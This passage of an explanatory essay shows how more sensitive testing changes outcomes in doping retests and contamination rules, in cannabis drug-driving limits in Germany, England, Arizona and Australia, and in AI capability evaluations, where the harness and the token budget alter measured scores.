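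Real drugs show the same pattern. In an early study of the steroid trenbolone, 63% of a radioactively labelled dose was excreted in urine within three days. But the former Russian anti-doping laboratory could detect a dose for 32 days, according to *Identification of Trenbolone Metabolites Using Hydrogen Isotope Ratio Mass Spectrometry*.

Chemists found long-term metabolites of two older steroids, stanozolol and oral turinabol, the second of which East Germany had given its athletes. Testing for these metabolites extended the detection period for both drugs from days to weeks. An athlete who had stopped taking either drug early enough to pass a test in 2008 or 2012 could now fail a retest of the same urine sample.

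### What the retests found

| | Beijing 2008 | London 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Samples chosen for retesting | 1,053 | 2,727 |
| Result | 65 cases by August 2017 | 73 violations |
| Cases or violations per 100 samples | 6.2 | 2.7 |

The number of Beijing samples comes from an IOC factsheet (2017), and the number of cases comes from IOC figures in German Sport University Cologne's *IOC – Retests for Beijing 2008 and London 2012*. The rates don't measure how common doping was, because the organisers chose samples partly by the risk of doping in each sport and country.

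Most of the London violations were discovered only because of the new steroid test, according to ITA (2022). Weightlifters committed 36 of the 73 violations and track and field athletes 28. The IOC withdrew 31 London medals and reallocated 46. It reallocated more than it withdrew because other athletes move up when someone loses a medal, so disqualifying one winner can lead to three new awards.

In July 2016 the IOC announced 30 failed retests from the Beijing Games, 23 of them by medallists, according to The Japan Times' *IOC announces 45 failed doping retests from Beijing, London* (2016). The eight-year limit ended the Beijing retesting programme soon afterwards. By then, retests from Beijing and London had led to the suspension of 41 athletes who would otherwise have been eligible for the Rio Olympics, according to the IOC.

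Even a new method may miss a drug. Chemists have known since the 1960s that trestolone builds muscle, and online shops sell it. Yet no laboratory has reported it in an athlete's sample in the last two decades. Piper, Fusshöller and Thevis (2025) suggest in *Investigations Into the Human Metabolism of Trestolone (7α‐Methyl‐19‐Nortestosterone)* that existing tests may be poor at detecting it.

### Does a retest change the rule?

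Defenders of retesting can argue that it only enforces the old rule. The London laboratories looked for substances that were already banned in 2012, and the code at the time forbade any amount of them. An athlete with oral turinabol in her urine broke the rule on the day she gave the sample, even though nobody could prove it until later.

This argument is convincing for drugs with no likely innocent source. Athletes who timed their last dose to beat the 2012 test were relying on a gap in enforcement and had no right to expect it to last.

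The case for retesting is less convincing when an athlete was exposed to a banned substance by accident. Someone who passed a test in 2012 had no reason to keep restaurant receipts or old supplement bottles. If a better test finds a trace seven years later, the athlete must still explain it under strict liability, but may no longer have the evidence to do so.

The Beijing retests produced a dispute of this kind. Laboratories found very low levels of clenbuterol in samples from athletes from several countries. Some farmers use the drug to make livestock leaner, and the authorities did not pursue the cases because contaminated meat in China could explain the results. The German broadcaster ARD questioned this explanation for the Jamaican athletes, pointing to preparations that the IOC and the Jamaican team had made before the Games, according to Sports Integrity Initiative's *The trouble with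 Ostarine*. Nobody has established that those athletes doped, and more tests on the stored urine are unlikely to show whether the drug came from meat.

### Alberto Contador's 0.05 ng/mL

In July 2010, on a rest day in the Tour de France, the Spanish cyclist Alberto Contador gave a urine sample that contained about 0.05 ng/mL of clenbuterol. He won the race a few days later but subsequently lost the title because of the finding.

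At the time, WADA required laboratories to be able to detect clenbuterol at 2 ng/mL, 40 times the concentration in Contador's sample. The Cologne laboratory that tested his sample could detect much lower concentrations than WADA required. He would have passed if the sample had gone to a laboratory that only just met the requirement.

Contador said the clenbuterol came from a steak. Earlier tests during the race had found none, so the trace was probably not left over from an ordinary dose. WADA and the international cycling federation suggested that it came from a transfusion of blood he had stored while taking the drug. In February 2012 the Court of Arbitration for Sport (CAS) found both explanations unlikely and thought a contaminated food supplement more probable. It banned him for two years and took away his Tour title. Under strict liability, it was enough that he could not prove where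 the drug came from, so the judges did not have to find that he had doped.

### A reporting level for meat

WADA warned athletes about contaminated meat in 2011, but laboratories still had to report every trace of clenbuterol as a positive test. In 2018 they reported 320 clenbuterol positives, more than for any other substance, according to *New Insights into the Metabolism of Methyltestosterone and Metandienone*. WADA acknowledged in its *Stakeholder Notice regarding meat contamination* (2019) that under the rules, officials could not investigate the source before treating the result as a violation.

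From 1 June 2019, WADA allowed laboratories to report clenbuterol below 5 ng/mL as an "atypical finding", according to the ju-jitsu federation JJIF. Contador's reading was a hundredth of that level. An atypical finding starts an investigation. If officials conclude that the drug came from meat, they can close the matter as "no case to answer", as UKAD explained to British athletes in *Meat Contamination Cases* (2019).

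Athletes could already avoid a ban by proving that they had eaten contaminated meat. *Meat contamination and what it means for athletes* (Hutchinson, 2019) describes how a hearing panel cleared the Thai badminton player Ratchanok Intanon in October 2019. The panel found that she had committed a violation but bore no fault for it. Under the new procedure, an athlete whose explanation holds up has not committed a violation.

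In 2021 WADA extended the procedure to three other livestock drugs (ractopamine, zilpaterol and zeranol) and applied it to readings at or below 5 ng/mL, according to Sport Resolutions' *WADA publishes stakeholder notices relating to meat and diuretics contamination cases*. It also approved reporting levels for diuretics at that time. WADA later set a reporting level for clomifene, a fertility drug, because farmers may give it to hens to increase egg production and the residue can reach athletes in eggs or chicken (*WADA publishes revised Technical Document, new Technical Document and new Technical Letter*).

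Whether contaminated meat is a plausible explanation depends on where the athlete has been eating. ITA's *Meat Contamination* (2025) warns athletes about China, Mexico and Guatemala. The US Anti-Doping Agency's *Anabolic Agents and Meat Contamination* calls positive tests from meat "exceedingly rare", but they can be rare overall and still be a risk in those countries. A trace of clenbuterol is weak evidence of doping in someone who has just returned from Mexico, but it deserves more suspicion in someone who has eaten only European beef.

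Laboratories may only estimate the concentration, and WADA does not let an athlete argue that the true figure was below the reporting level. If a laboratory reads 5.2 ng/mL and the true concentration is 4.9, the athlete has still committed a violation. The EU's rule for GM crops in feed, by contrast, resolves that uncertainty in the importer's favor.

### One reading, two histories

Supporters of reporting levels argue that a few hundredths of a nanogram cannot help anyone win a race, and that a rule against doping should not punish athletes for traces that came from food. Opponents reply that a low reading may be left over from a dose that did help. An athlete can train on a drug for weeks, stop before a competition and arrive with only a trace.

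A simple model shows why the laboratory cannot settle this from one sample. If a drug halves every *h* days, then the concentration *t* days after its peak is:

C = peak × (½)^(t/h)

The laboratory measures C and may know *h* from studies of volunteers. It does not know the peak or the time since the peak, and one equation cannot determine both. In this invented example, the drug halves every 1.5 days:

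| | Contaminated steak | Deliberate dose |
|---|---|---|
| Peak | 0.1 ng/mL | 10 ng/mL |
| Time from peak to test | 1.5 days | 11.5 days |
| Three days before the test | None | 0.2 ng/mL |
| At the test | 0.05 ng/mL | 0.05 ng/mL |
| Three days after the test | 0.0125 ng/mL | 0.0125 ng/mL |

An earlier sample would separate the two cases, which is why Contador's clean tests earlier in the race mattered. A second metabolite that disappears quickly can also help, since finding it suggests the drug entered the body recently. A more precise instrument would not help, because the two concentrations are the same. Another sample three days later would not help either.

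In the example, the concentration from the deliberate dose falls to 5 ng/mL after a day and a half, and a good laboratory can still detect the drug for at least ten more days. A reporting level that made laboratories ignore such low readings would let dopers go unreported for that whole period. WADA's compromise for the livestock drugs is better because low readings still lead to an investigation, although some dopers will escape punishment by plausibly claiming that the drug came from meat.

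The discovery of long-term metabolites made the London retests so effective, but it has also made it harder to tell who doped. Chemists choose these metabolites because they remain after everything else has gone, so they are often the only thing a laboratory finds. *Further Insights Into the Metabolism of LGD‐4033 in Human Urine* notes that over the past decade some findings of this kind have been linked to accidental exposure. Athletes now challenge them on that ground.

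### Twenty-three swimmers and a tennis player

Most drugs have no reporting level for contamination, so the outcome of a trace finding depends on what officials believe about its source. In January 2021, 23 Chinese swimmers tested positive for trimetazidine, a heart drug, around a national competition. Their samples contained about 0.1 to 1.7 ng/mL of it. The Chinese anti-doping agency reported traces of the drug in the kitchen of the swimmers' hotel and concluded that their food had been contaminated. It closed the cases without suspending or naming anyone.

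WADA did not appeal. It noted that some swimmers had tested positive and negative within a short time, which did not fit the steady decline expected after a deliberate dose. But nobody explained how a prescription heart drug had got into the kitchen. The public learned of the cases only in April 2024, from the New York Times and ARD. Eric Cottier, a former Swiss prosecutor whom WADA asked to review its conduct, found its decision not to appeal reasonable.

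The Russian figure skater Kamila Valieva had about 2.1 ng/mL of the same drug in a sample from December 2021, not much more than the highest concentration among the swimmers. She blamed her grandfather's medicine but could not prove it, and CAS banned her for four years. The outcomes differed because the swimmers had shared a hotel and their pattern of results pointed to food, while Valieva's explanation involved a single household. Even so, critics had reason to complain that her case went to a full hearing and the swimmers' cases ended in private.

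The tennis player Jannik Sinner tested positive twice in March 2024 for clostebol, an anabolic steroid. The samples contained 0.086 and 0.076 ng/mL of a clostebol metabolite. Sinner said his physiotherapist had used a spray containing clostebol on his own cut finger and then massaged Sinner without gloves. An independent tribunal accepted this explanation in August 2024 and found that Sinner was not at fault, but he lost his results and prize money from the Indian Wells tournament.

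WADA appealed, accepting that he had not meant to cheat but holding him responsible for his staff's mistakes. In February 2025 the two sides settled on a three-month ban. The ban was for poor supervision of a medical kit, which has little to do with the purpose of a doping ban. But WADA's position is understandable, because if athletes could avoid penalties by blaming careless staff, they would have a reason to hire careless staff.

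Sinner's team identified the spray quickly and could afford lawyers and experts. An athlete with less money may test positive for the same trace amount and never discover the source.

### Contamination under the 2027 code

WADA's new code tries to deal with both accidental exposure and false claims of it. According to Triathlon Magazine's *Contamination*, WADA's guide to the code calls accidental exposure "a legitimate problem" but warns that dopers use contamination as "a public relations excuse or legal defence".

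Bird & Bird's *The 2027 World Anti-Doping Code* explains that the new Code replaces the category of "contaminated products" with a wider one, "contaminated source". The old provision suited supplements with undeclared ingredients, and the new one also covers other routes, such as contact with another person. An athlete who shows that the substance came from such a source, and that he or she was not significantly at fault, faces a penalty ranging from a reprimand to a two-year ban. If no reasonable person would have expected any risk, a panel may find no fault and impose no ban.

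An athlete who cannot identify the source can still have a four-year ban reduced to two years, but only with reliable scientific evidence that the finding does not fit intentional use. WADA calls this option the "narrowest of corridors". Its example is a tiny amount of the drug together with metabolites that point to very recent exposure, or with other samples showing that the trace was not left over from a larger dose. This evidence distinguishes the two columns in the table above. Testimony, a clean record and lie-detector results are not enough.

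The code also covers cases like that of the Chinese swimmers. An anti-doping agency that wants to drop a positive test outside the normal process must first notify the athlete, impose any compulsory suspension and ask an Independent Review Expert for an opinion. WADA and everyone else with a right of appeal receive a copy of the request. The agency can reject the expert's advice, but if CAS later finds a violation, the agency must pay the appellants' costs and may face proceedings for breaking the code. Cottier had recommended an outside check, and WADA's *Summary of Major Changes* links the new procedure to his report.

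## Driving laws that forbid any trace of cannabis

Drivers who test positive for cannabis have usually taken it on purpose, so the argument is about when they took it, not how it got into their bodies, as it usually is in doping cases. Drug-driving laws are meant to keep impaired people off the road, but THC, the main intoxicating substance in cannabis, can stay in the blood for days or weeks after its effects have ended. More sensitive tests can detect THC for longer after use, so under a zero-tolerance law they lengthen the time a driver has to wait before driving legally.

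### Three kinds of law

SGRM's *THC-Grenzwert im Strassenverkehr*, a Swiss report on THC limits, distinguishes three approaches. Under an effect-based law, prosecutors must prove that the drug impaired the driver. Under a "per se" law, a concentration above a fixed limit is enough. Under a zero-tolerance law, any confirmed THC is an offence, and some of these laws also cover its breakdown products.

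Most American states require proof of impairment, according to *Cannabis and Driving*, a 2021 review. Impairment is hard to prove because researchers have not agreed on how to measure impaired driving. Another six states have fixed THC limits and twelve have zero tolerance, as Fitzgerald, Umlauf and colleagues (2025) report in *Per Se Driving Under the Influence of Cannabis Statutes*. Under both kinds of law, prosecutors do not have to argue about how someone drove, but they rely on a blood test that works much less well for cannabis than for alcohol.

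### Why alcohol is easier to measure

Alcohol spreads through the water in the body, so the amount in a driver's blood is a good guide to the amount reaching the brain. Alcohol usually becomes undetectable within 24 to 48 hours.

The concentration of THC in the blood typically peaks at more than 100 ng/ml while a person is still smoking, then falls below 2 ng/ml within four hours, according to Preuss, Huestis and colleagues (2021) in *Cannabis Use and Car Crashes*. The effects peak later, after 20 to 30 minutes, and fade more slowly than the concentration. THC dissolves in fat, and the bodies of regular users store it and release it back into the blood for up to 30 days.

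A driver who smoked cannabis three hours ago for the first time in months could have 2 ng/ml of THC in their blood. So could a daily smoker who stopped two days ago, but only the first driver is likely to be impaired.

Crash statistics also show a much stronger link between alcohol and crashes than between cannabis and crashes. Fitzgerald and colleagues cite research in which drivers with 0.08% alcohol in their blood had 13 times the usual odds of a fatal crash, while cannabis use raised the odds of a crash to 1.32 times the usual odds. The two figures are not strictly comparable because the alcohol figure counts only fatal crashes. Another study, of 3,000 crashes, found no extra risk among drivers with detectable THC after adjusting for other factors. This does not show that driving straight after smoking is safe, because many drivers with detectable THC smoked days earlier, and including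 them may hide a higher risk among the rest.

### The San Diego simulator trial

Marcotte, Umlauf and colleagues (2022), in *Driving Performance and Cannabis Users’ Perception of Safety*, randomly assigned 191 regular users to smoke a cigarette with 13.4% THC, 5.9% THC or almost none. The volunteers had up to ten minutes to smoke as they would at home to get high. They drove in a simulator before smoking and four times afterwards. A single score combined swerving, variation in speed, how closely a driver matched the speed changes of the car in front, and correct answers to a second task on a tablet.

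| Time after smoking | How much worse the THC group drove than the placebo group, in standard deviations | THC smokers willing to drive |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 0.59 | 47.5% |
| 1 hour 30 minutes | 0.55 | 68.6% |
| 3 hours 30 minutes | 0.29 (not statistically significant) | 90% |
| 4 hours 30 minutes | −0.03 | 93.2% |

Cannabis made people drive worse for at least an hour and a half, and many thought they had recovered before they had. But the amount of THC in their blood did not predict who would drive badly. At 30 minutes, the correlation between blood THC and driving performance was practically zero (0.025). The weaker cigarette produced more THC in the blood than the stronger one, an average of 50.6 ng/ml against 32.7, because people smoked the two cigarettes differently.

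The dose may still matter. The volunteers chose their own dose, and the heaviest users had about five times as much THC in their blood as the lightest users without feeling higher or driving worse. They had probably developed a tolerance and smoked more to overcome it, which would hide the effect of the dose in comparisons between people. *Potency-related effects of smoked cannabis on simulated driving performance*, a 2026 trial in Toronto, gave each volunteer a placebo and three strengths of cannabis, with up to 165 milligrams of THC, and found that blood THC correlated with weaving and reaction time. More THC probably impairs a given person more, but the police do not know a driver's tolerance when they take a blood sample.

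### THC after days without cannabis

Fitzgerald and colleagues used blood samples taken from 190 of the San Diego volunteers before they smoked. The researchers had told everyone to avoid cannabis for at least 48 hours, and about three-quarters said they had gone three days or more without it. Even so, 43% had at least 0.5 ng/ml of THC in their blood, 24% had at least 2 ng/ml and 5.3% had at least 5 ng/ml. Several American states set their fixed limits at 2 or 5 ng/ml. The researchers treated 0.5 ng/ml as the zero-tolerance limit because it was the lowest concentration their method could measure, so a more sensitive method would probably have found THC in more than 43% of the volunteers.

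The highest reading, 16.2 ng/ml, came from a 39-year-old woman who used cannabis almost every day and said she had stopped two and a half days earlier. She drove slightly better than average before smoking in the laboratory. Her THC rose to 135 ng/ml after she smoked and was back at 16.5 five hours later, which suggests that about 16 was her normal level.

Volunteers above each of the three limits drove about as well as those below. For the 5 ng/ml limit, however, the comparison rests on only ten people, so the study could have missed a real difference. Some volunteers may also have smoked during the 48 hours they spent at home, although a saliva test on the day screened out those with more than 5 ng/ml of THC.

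Supervised studies have also found that THC persists after people stop using cannabis. Fitzgerald and colleagues describe a study of 21 people in a detoxification unit, one of whom stayed above 5 ng/ml for five days. In another supervised study, 89% of participants had at least one sample with more THC than the day before, although they had taken none in between. A driver could therefore test negative one day and positive the next without using cannabis again.

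THC levels are higher after shorter breaks from cannabis. *Indeterminacy of cannabis impairment and ∆9-tetrahydrocannabinol (∆9-THC) levels in blood and breath* (Wurz and DeGregorio, 2022) reports that 16 of 30 people exceeded 5 ng/ml after 12 hours without cannabis and showed no impairment, but both the abstinence and the lack of impairment were self-reported. In *Driving by frequent cannabis users 'the morning after' last use* (2026), the average THC level was 2.8 ng/ml and the median was 1.2, so a few high readings pulled the average up.

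Whether heavy users drive worse between sessions is less certain. Mastropietro, Rattigan and colleagues (2025), in *Short-term residual effects of smoked cannabis on simulated driving performance*, found no link between the San Diego volunteers' past use and their driving after an average of five days without cannabis. The 18 heaviest users also drove as well as 12 non-users. The comparison is small and draws on the same volunteers as the 2022 trial, so it adds little independent evidence.

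An earlier study found that 28 heavy cannabis users who had gone at least 12 hours without the drug drove worse than non-users. The difference came mainly from those who had started using cannabis before age 16, and it shrank when the researchers adjusted for impulsiveness. Some of the users may therefore have driven worse for reasons unrelated to cannabis.

### The German ruling of 2004

German law made it an offence to drive "under the effect" of cannabis and treated any THC in the blood as proof of that effect. When the legislature wrote this rule in the 1990s, it expressly assumed that the effects lasted as long as the traces. It believed that laboratories could find THC in blood for only a few hours after use.

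At about 9:30 one evening in November 2002, a man smoked a joint. Sixteen hours later he drove to a police station about another matter. Officers noticed physical signs of drug use and gave him a voluntary urine test, which was positive. A university laboratory then found less than 0.5 ng/ml of THC in his blood. A local court fined him and temporarily banned him from driving, and an appeal court upheld the decision, reasoning that the law contained a "true zero limit".

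Germany's Federal Constitutional Court (BVerfG) overturned both decisions in *1 BvR 2652/03* (2004). The federal prosecutor general had agreed with the man's complaint. He told the judges that laboratories could now find traces of THC for several days and sometimes weeks, so the legislature's assumption no longer held for cannabis. The judges concluded that punishing someone for a trace alone restricted his freedom more than road safety could justify.

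The judges left the law in place but required a concentration high enough to make it possible that the driver had been impaired, and accepted 1 ng/ml as that level. Germany's commission on drug limits had recommended this figure in November 2002, and other German courts were already using it. Some experts thought effects began only above 1 ng/ml, while others thought effects could not be ruled out from 1 ng/ml upward.

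American judges had refused to make an exception to the Delaney Clause for dyes with trivial risks, because Congress had considered one and rejected it. The German judges had more freedom because their statute punished driving under the effect of a drug, and the legislature had recorded the belief about blood tests that led it to treat any trace as proof.

The ruling also stopped the rule from becoming stricter as tests improved. If the THC in a regular user's blood halves every two days, a laboratory that lowers its detection limit from 1 to 0.1 ng/ml can detect it for almost a week longer. Under the "true zero limit", the driver would have had to wait that much longer before driving, but under the court's reading the extra sensitivity made no difference.

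### From 1 to 3.5 ng/ml

Germany legalised the possession of limited amounts of cannabis in April 2024. The new law instructed an expert group to propose the THC concentration at which people can, as a rule, no longer drive safely. The experts answered that science could not identify one. They proposed instead a level at which an effect on driving was "not remote", meaning possible but not probable. The Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Sechsten Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und weiterer straßenverkehrsrechtlicher Vorschriften* (2024), the bill that put this into law, explains how they arrived at the number:

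1. They started from 3.5 ng/ml, the average concentration at which occasional users may be as impaired as someone with 0.2 grams of alcohol per kilogram of blood. Germany's general alcohol limit is 0.5.
2. They subtracted 1 ng/ml because THC declines between a traffic stop and the blood sample.
3. They added 1 ng/ml to allow for measurement error, which they put at 40% of the remaining 2.5.

The two adjustments cancel out, so the limit is 3.5 again. A driver whose sample measures exactly 3.5 may have a true level of only 2.5 when it is taken, but would have had about 3.5 while driving.

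Supporters of the change described the old limit of 1 ng/ml as only the level at which laboratories could prove THC was present. The toxicologist Frank Mußhoff (2024), in *Vorabstellungnahme zur Öffentlichen Anhörung des Verkehrsausschusses des Deutschen Bundestages*, called this false, because laboratories can detect as little as 0.1 ng/ml. He was right. The Constitutional Court had accepted 1 ng/ml because experts thought effects were possible from that level. By raising the limit, the legislature chose to tolerate a little more risk, about as much as it thought society already accepts from small amounts of alcohol.

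A Bundesrat paper published by the Bundestag in 2024 criticized the higher limit as putting cannabis users' mobility ahead of other people's safety. At a Bundestag hearing that June, the motorists' club ADAC warned of "false positives" among habitual users under the old limit. Ingo Koßmann of the Federal Highway Research Institute told the Bundestag that a general accident risk begins only at about 7 ng/ml, twice the proposed limit.

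The new limit took effect on 22 August 2024, according to the Deutscher Verkehrsgerichtstag, a German conference on traffic law. A first offence normally carries a €500 fine and a one-month driving ban. Patients who take prescribed cannabis as directed are exempt. Anyone over the limit who has also been drinking faces a higher fine.

For new drivers and those under 21, the limit is still 1 ng/ml, but the statute does not mention the number. The bill's sponsors feared that young people would otherwise try to stay just under it. They also rejected a literal limit of zero, mainly because it would be difficult to measure.

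Germany measures THC in serum, the liquid left after blood clots, while the San Diego figures are for whole blood. Serum usually contains 1.5 to 2 times as much THC as whole blood, so the old German limit corresponds to about 0.5 to 0.7 ng/ml in whole blood and the new one to about 2. By this rough conversion, around four in ten of the San Diego volunteers would have exceeded the old limit days after their last joint, and around a quarter would still exceed the new one. The Bundestag bill accepts that some frequent users will exceed 3.5 ng/ml even if they never drive while high. Its sponsors therefore wanted police to use sensitive saliva tests first, to pick out people who had used cannabis recently.

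### Arizona, England and Australia

Arizona law banned driving with any amount of an illegal drug "or its metabolite" in the body. In *State ex rel. Montgomery v. Harris* (2014), prosecutors charged a driver whose blood contained only carboxy-THC, a breakdown product that is not intoxicating and can remain for about a month. The state conceded that, under its reading of the law, it could prosecute someone if a laboratory detected carboxy-THC five years after use. The Arizona Supreme Court found this absurd and held that "metabolite" covered only substances that can cause impairment.

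That ruling left the ban on THC itself in place, so a regular user could still break the law by driving days after smoking. Arizona's voters changed this in 2020, when they legalised cannabis and required prosecutors to show at least slight impairment.

Since March 2015, England and Wales have had a limit of 2 micrograms of THC per litre of whole blood (2 ng/ml), which is close to Germany's current limit. The British government called its approach to illegal drugs "zero tolerance", but set the limits high enough to exclude accidental exposure, such as breathing in someone else's smoke. Its expert panel had recommended 5 micrograms per litre for THC, based on the risk to road safety. Patients have a defence if they took a prescribed drug as directed and were not impaired.

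The British limit does not become stricter when laboratories improve, so it is more predictable than a ban on any trace. But a concentration too high to come from passive smoking shows only that a person probably used cannabis. It does not show that he or she was still feeling the effects, which is what the German limit is meant to address.

Australian police mainly test saliva at the roadside. Victoria began random tests in December 2004, and the other states followed. A driver whose saliva is confirmed to contain THC commits an offence even if they show no sign of impairment.

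Saliva tests identify recent cannabis use better than blood tests do. In the San Diego trial, the researchers excluded only seven people for having more than 5 ng/ml of THC in their saliva, yet 43% of the remaining participants had measurable THC in their blood. This advantage depends on the cut-off, because if any confirmed trace counts, a more sensitive saliva test will also catch people who used cannabis longer ago.

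Patients who take prescribed cannabis daily have the most trouble complying with such a rule, because they may never be free of THC. Tasmania exempts those who use it as prescribed. In Victoria, driving with THC in saliva is still an offence for patients, but since March 2025 magistrates have been able to let them keep their licences if they were not impaired. There is little evidence on how patients drive. In *The effects of orally ingested Delta-9-Tetrahydrocannabinol on drivers’ hazard perception*, medicinal users left a larger gap to the car in front after taking THC oil, but did not wait for longer gaps in traffic before pulling out. They may compensate for the drug in some situations but not others.

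### The case for zero tolerance

The German judges who rejected convictions for mere traces still saw good reasons for the law, the first of which was deterrence. Drivers do not have to guess how much THC is in their blood or how strongly it is affecting them, so the rule should be easy to obey. The San Diego trial supports this point, because two-thirds of the THC smokers were willing to drive after 90 minutes, when their driving was still about as bad as it had been at 30 minutes.

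Zero-tolerance laws also make offences easier to prove, because police can rarely show afterwards how badly a drug affected a driver, particularly one who did not crash or swerve. Since scientists could not say which amounts were dangerous, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court (BVerfG) accepted that no other rule would be equally effective and allowed a stricter rule for drugs than for alcohol. Twenty years later, the German expert group still could not name the concentration at which driving becomes unsafe.

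These arguments are strongest for people who have just smoked. Someone who waits three days before driving has done what a road-safety law should encourage, but has no practical way of knowing whether a laboratory will still find THC. Regular users can be sure of complying only if they give up either cannabis or driving. Legislators who want to ban cannabis may accept this, but where the drug is legal or a doctor has prescribed it, a traffic law ends up restricting what people do at home.

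The detection limit depends on the laboratory's equipment, so it should not be the legal limit, even though there is no agreed danger level. A fixed low limit such as the German or British one is just as easy to prove in court and deters recent smokers about as well. It will still convict some sober people and miss some impaired ones, so police also need to look for signs of impairment. The German bill requires a blood sample from any driver who shows such signs, even if the saliva test is negative.

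## How the method of testing changes an AI model's measured ability

A more sensitive instrument detects THC in drivers who would have tested negative on the old one. Tests of AI models have a similar problem, because the same model can fail a task under one set-up and complete it under another.

In a capability evaluation, researchers give a model tasks, such as repairing a program, solving a mathematics problem or breaking into a simulated computer network, and measure how well it does. Companies that have set capability thresholds use the results to judge whether a model has reached one.

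Elicitation is everything testers do to draw out a model's best performance. They can improve the instructions, supply tools, fine-tune the model (train it a little further) or let it work for longer. They also choose the harness, the software that passes tasks to the model, carries out its commands and controls how much of its earlier work the model can see.

A score is normally a lower bound on what a model can do. A model that completes a task without cheating has the ability, but one that fails may lack the ability, or may have run out of time or needed a tool that a later user will give it. A failure is therefore like a negative residue test, which shows only that the method used did not detect any residue.

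### Gains without expensive retraining

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) reviews techniques applied after a model's initial training. It sorts them into five types: tool use, prompting methods, scaffolding (software that organises the model's work), choosing among several solutions, and generating data. Different techniques help with different tasks, so the paper converts each improvement into a "compute-equivalent gain", the extra training computation that would have raised the score by the same amount.

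Most of the techniques improved performance more than using five times as much computation in training would have, and some improved it more than using twenty times as much. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% of the original training. Someone might therefore spend under $100,000 fine-tuning a model that cost $10 million to train and get an improvement that would otherwise have required a $50 million model.

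The review included no new experiments, and researchers are more likely to publish techniques that work, so the typical gain may be smaller. But the review identified a lasting problem for testers, which is that many people besides the developer can improve a model after its release, in ways the developer's test may not have covered.

### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple turn-based games without instructions. A player has to work out the rules and the goal, and the score depends on how many actions the player takes compared with a human. People can solve all the games, but OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8%.

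OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributed Sol's low score to the harness, which discarded the model's private reasoning after each move. The model then had to work out the game again from a record of moves and brief notes. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarized older material instead of deleting it (compaction), Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

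Although OpenAI had an interest in a higher score, it already used both settings in its own products, so the low score was a poor guide to what its customers could do with the model.

ARC Prize, the organisation behind the games, tested GPT-6 Astra both ways in September 2026. Its Standard harness carries forward only the notes that the model chooses to keep. Its Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI's features for preserving reasoning and summarising long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the scores at each setting for how much the model reasons:

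| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Changing the harness affected Astra's score more than changing the reasoning effort did. With the adapter and no reasoning effort, Astra scored 34 points higher than its best Standard result. The 99.9% run also cost less than the 62.7% run ($18,817 versus $26,098).

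ARC Prize reports both results because they are useful for different purposes. The Standard harness tests every company's model under the same conditions, so the ranking is fair. The higher score matters more for a safety decision because users can access the features that produced it.

Astra's score of 99.9% and Sol's 7.8% came from different harnesses. Many people compared the two figures, including the technology news site TNW, which later pointed out the difference in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, about 55 points more than Sol. The other 37 points came from testing Astra on a different harness.

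### The computing budget

Models read and write text in fragments called tokens, and testers usually cap the number a model may use on a task. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, studied the effect of this cap with the security company Irregular. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes attempts of up to 50 million tokens. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the cap was raised from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

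Each doubling of the token budget added roughly the same amount to the success rate. AISI suggested that a model with 5% success at 2 million tokens might reach 30% at 50 million, enough to cross a capability threshold. An attempt capped at 50 million tokens cost only about $10 on average. Testing is still expensive because evaluators need to run many tasks several times each, while an attacker may need only one success.

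A low token cap cuts off the longest tasks first. AISI's *More compute, more capability* found that the number of tokens a model needs grows roughly in line with the time the task would take a skilled person. A one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour-long task millions, and a week's work billions. One of AISI's simulated network attacks, "The Last Ones", would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens.

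Researchers often summarise such results as a time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes with a given probability. For the best models on AISI's narrower cyber tasks, raising the token budget from 2.5 million to 50 million lifted the 80% time horizon from about 2 hours to 14. As of May 2026, the longest task in that set took 12 hours, so the 14-hour figure is probably an extrapolation.

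The larger budget also made recent progress look about 60% faster. If horizons double every five months at the small budget, they double about every three months at the larger one.

AISI has nevertheless kept the 2.5-million cap for tracking progress. Its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* explains that the cap makes results comparable over time, and that without it recent models succeed too often for anyone to calculate a horizon. The cap is sensible for measuring a trend, but AISI acknowledges that it understates what the models can do.

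### Where a larger budget adds little

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, gave six models much larger budgets than usual on five sets of tasks outside cybersecurity. They compared the results with those at the top of the usual range:

| Tasks | Usual budget, in tokens | Larger budget | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (expert mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
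| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| TerminalBench (computer commands) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

The mathematics figure comes from only 12 problems, and the gain varied widely between models. The gains on the software tasks were small partly because the budgets were already large. On HealthBench, though, a budget more than 600 times larger made almost no difference. AISI thinks extra computing helps most when a model can check its own work, for example by running code.

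The effect of spending also varies within cybersecurity. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) reports that success on Cybench, a test of attack skills, rose with spending, but that extra spending brought no meaningful improvement on BOTS v1, a defensive test.

A better harness may only make a model faster. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) compared two harnesses, Codex and Terminus-2, on TerminalBench. OpenAI's models scored much higher with Codex under the usual time limit, but most of the gap disappeared when the researchers extended the limit up to 32-fold. Someone who tested only at the usual limit could conclude that a model was less capable when its harness was just slower.

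### A new model, new tasks or new scoring

Extra tokens and a better harness can reveal more of the same model's ability, much as a better instrument finds more DES in the same liver. A score can also rise because the testers used a new model, different tasks or a different scoring rule, but none of these changes is like using a more sensitive instrument.

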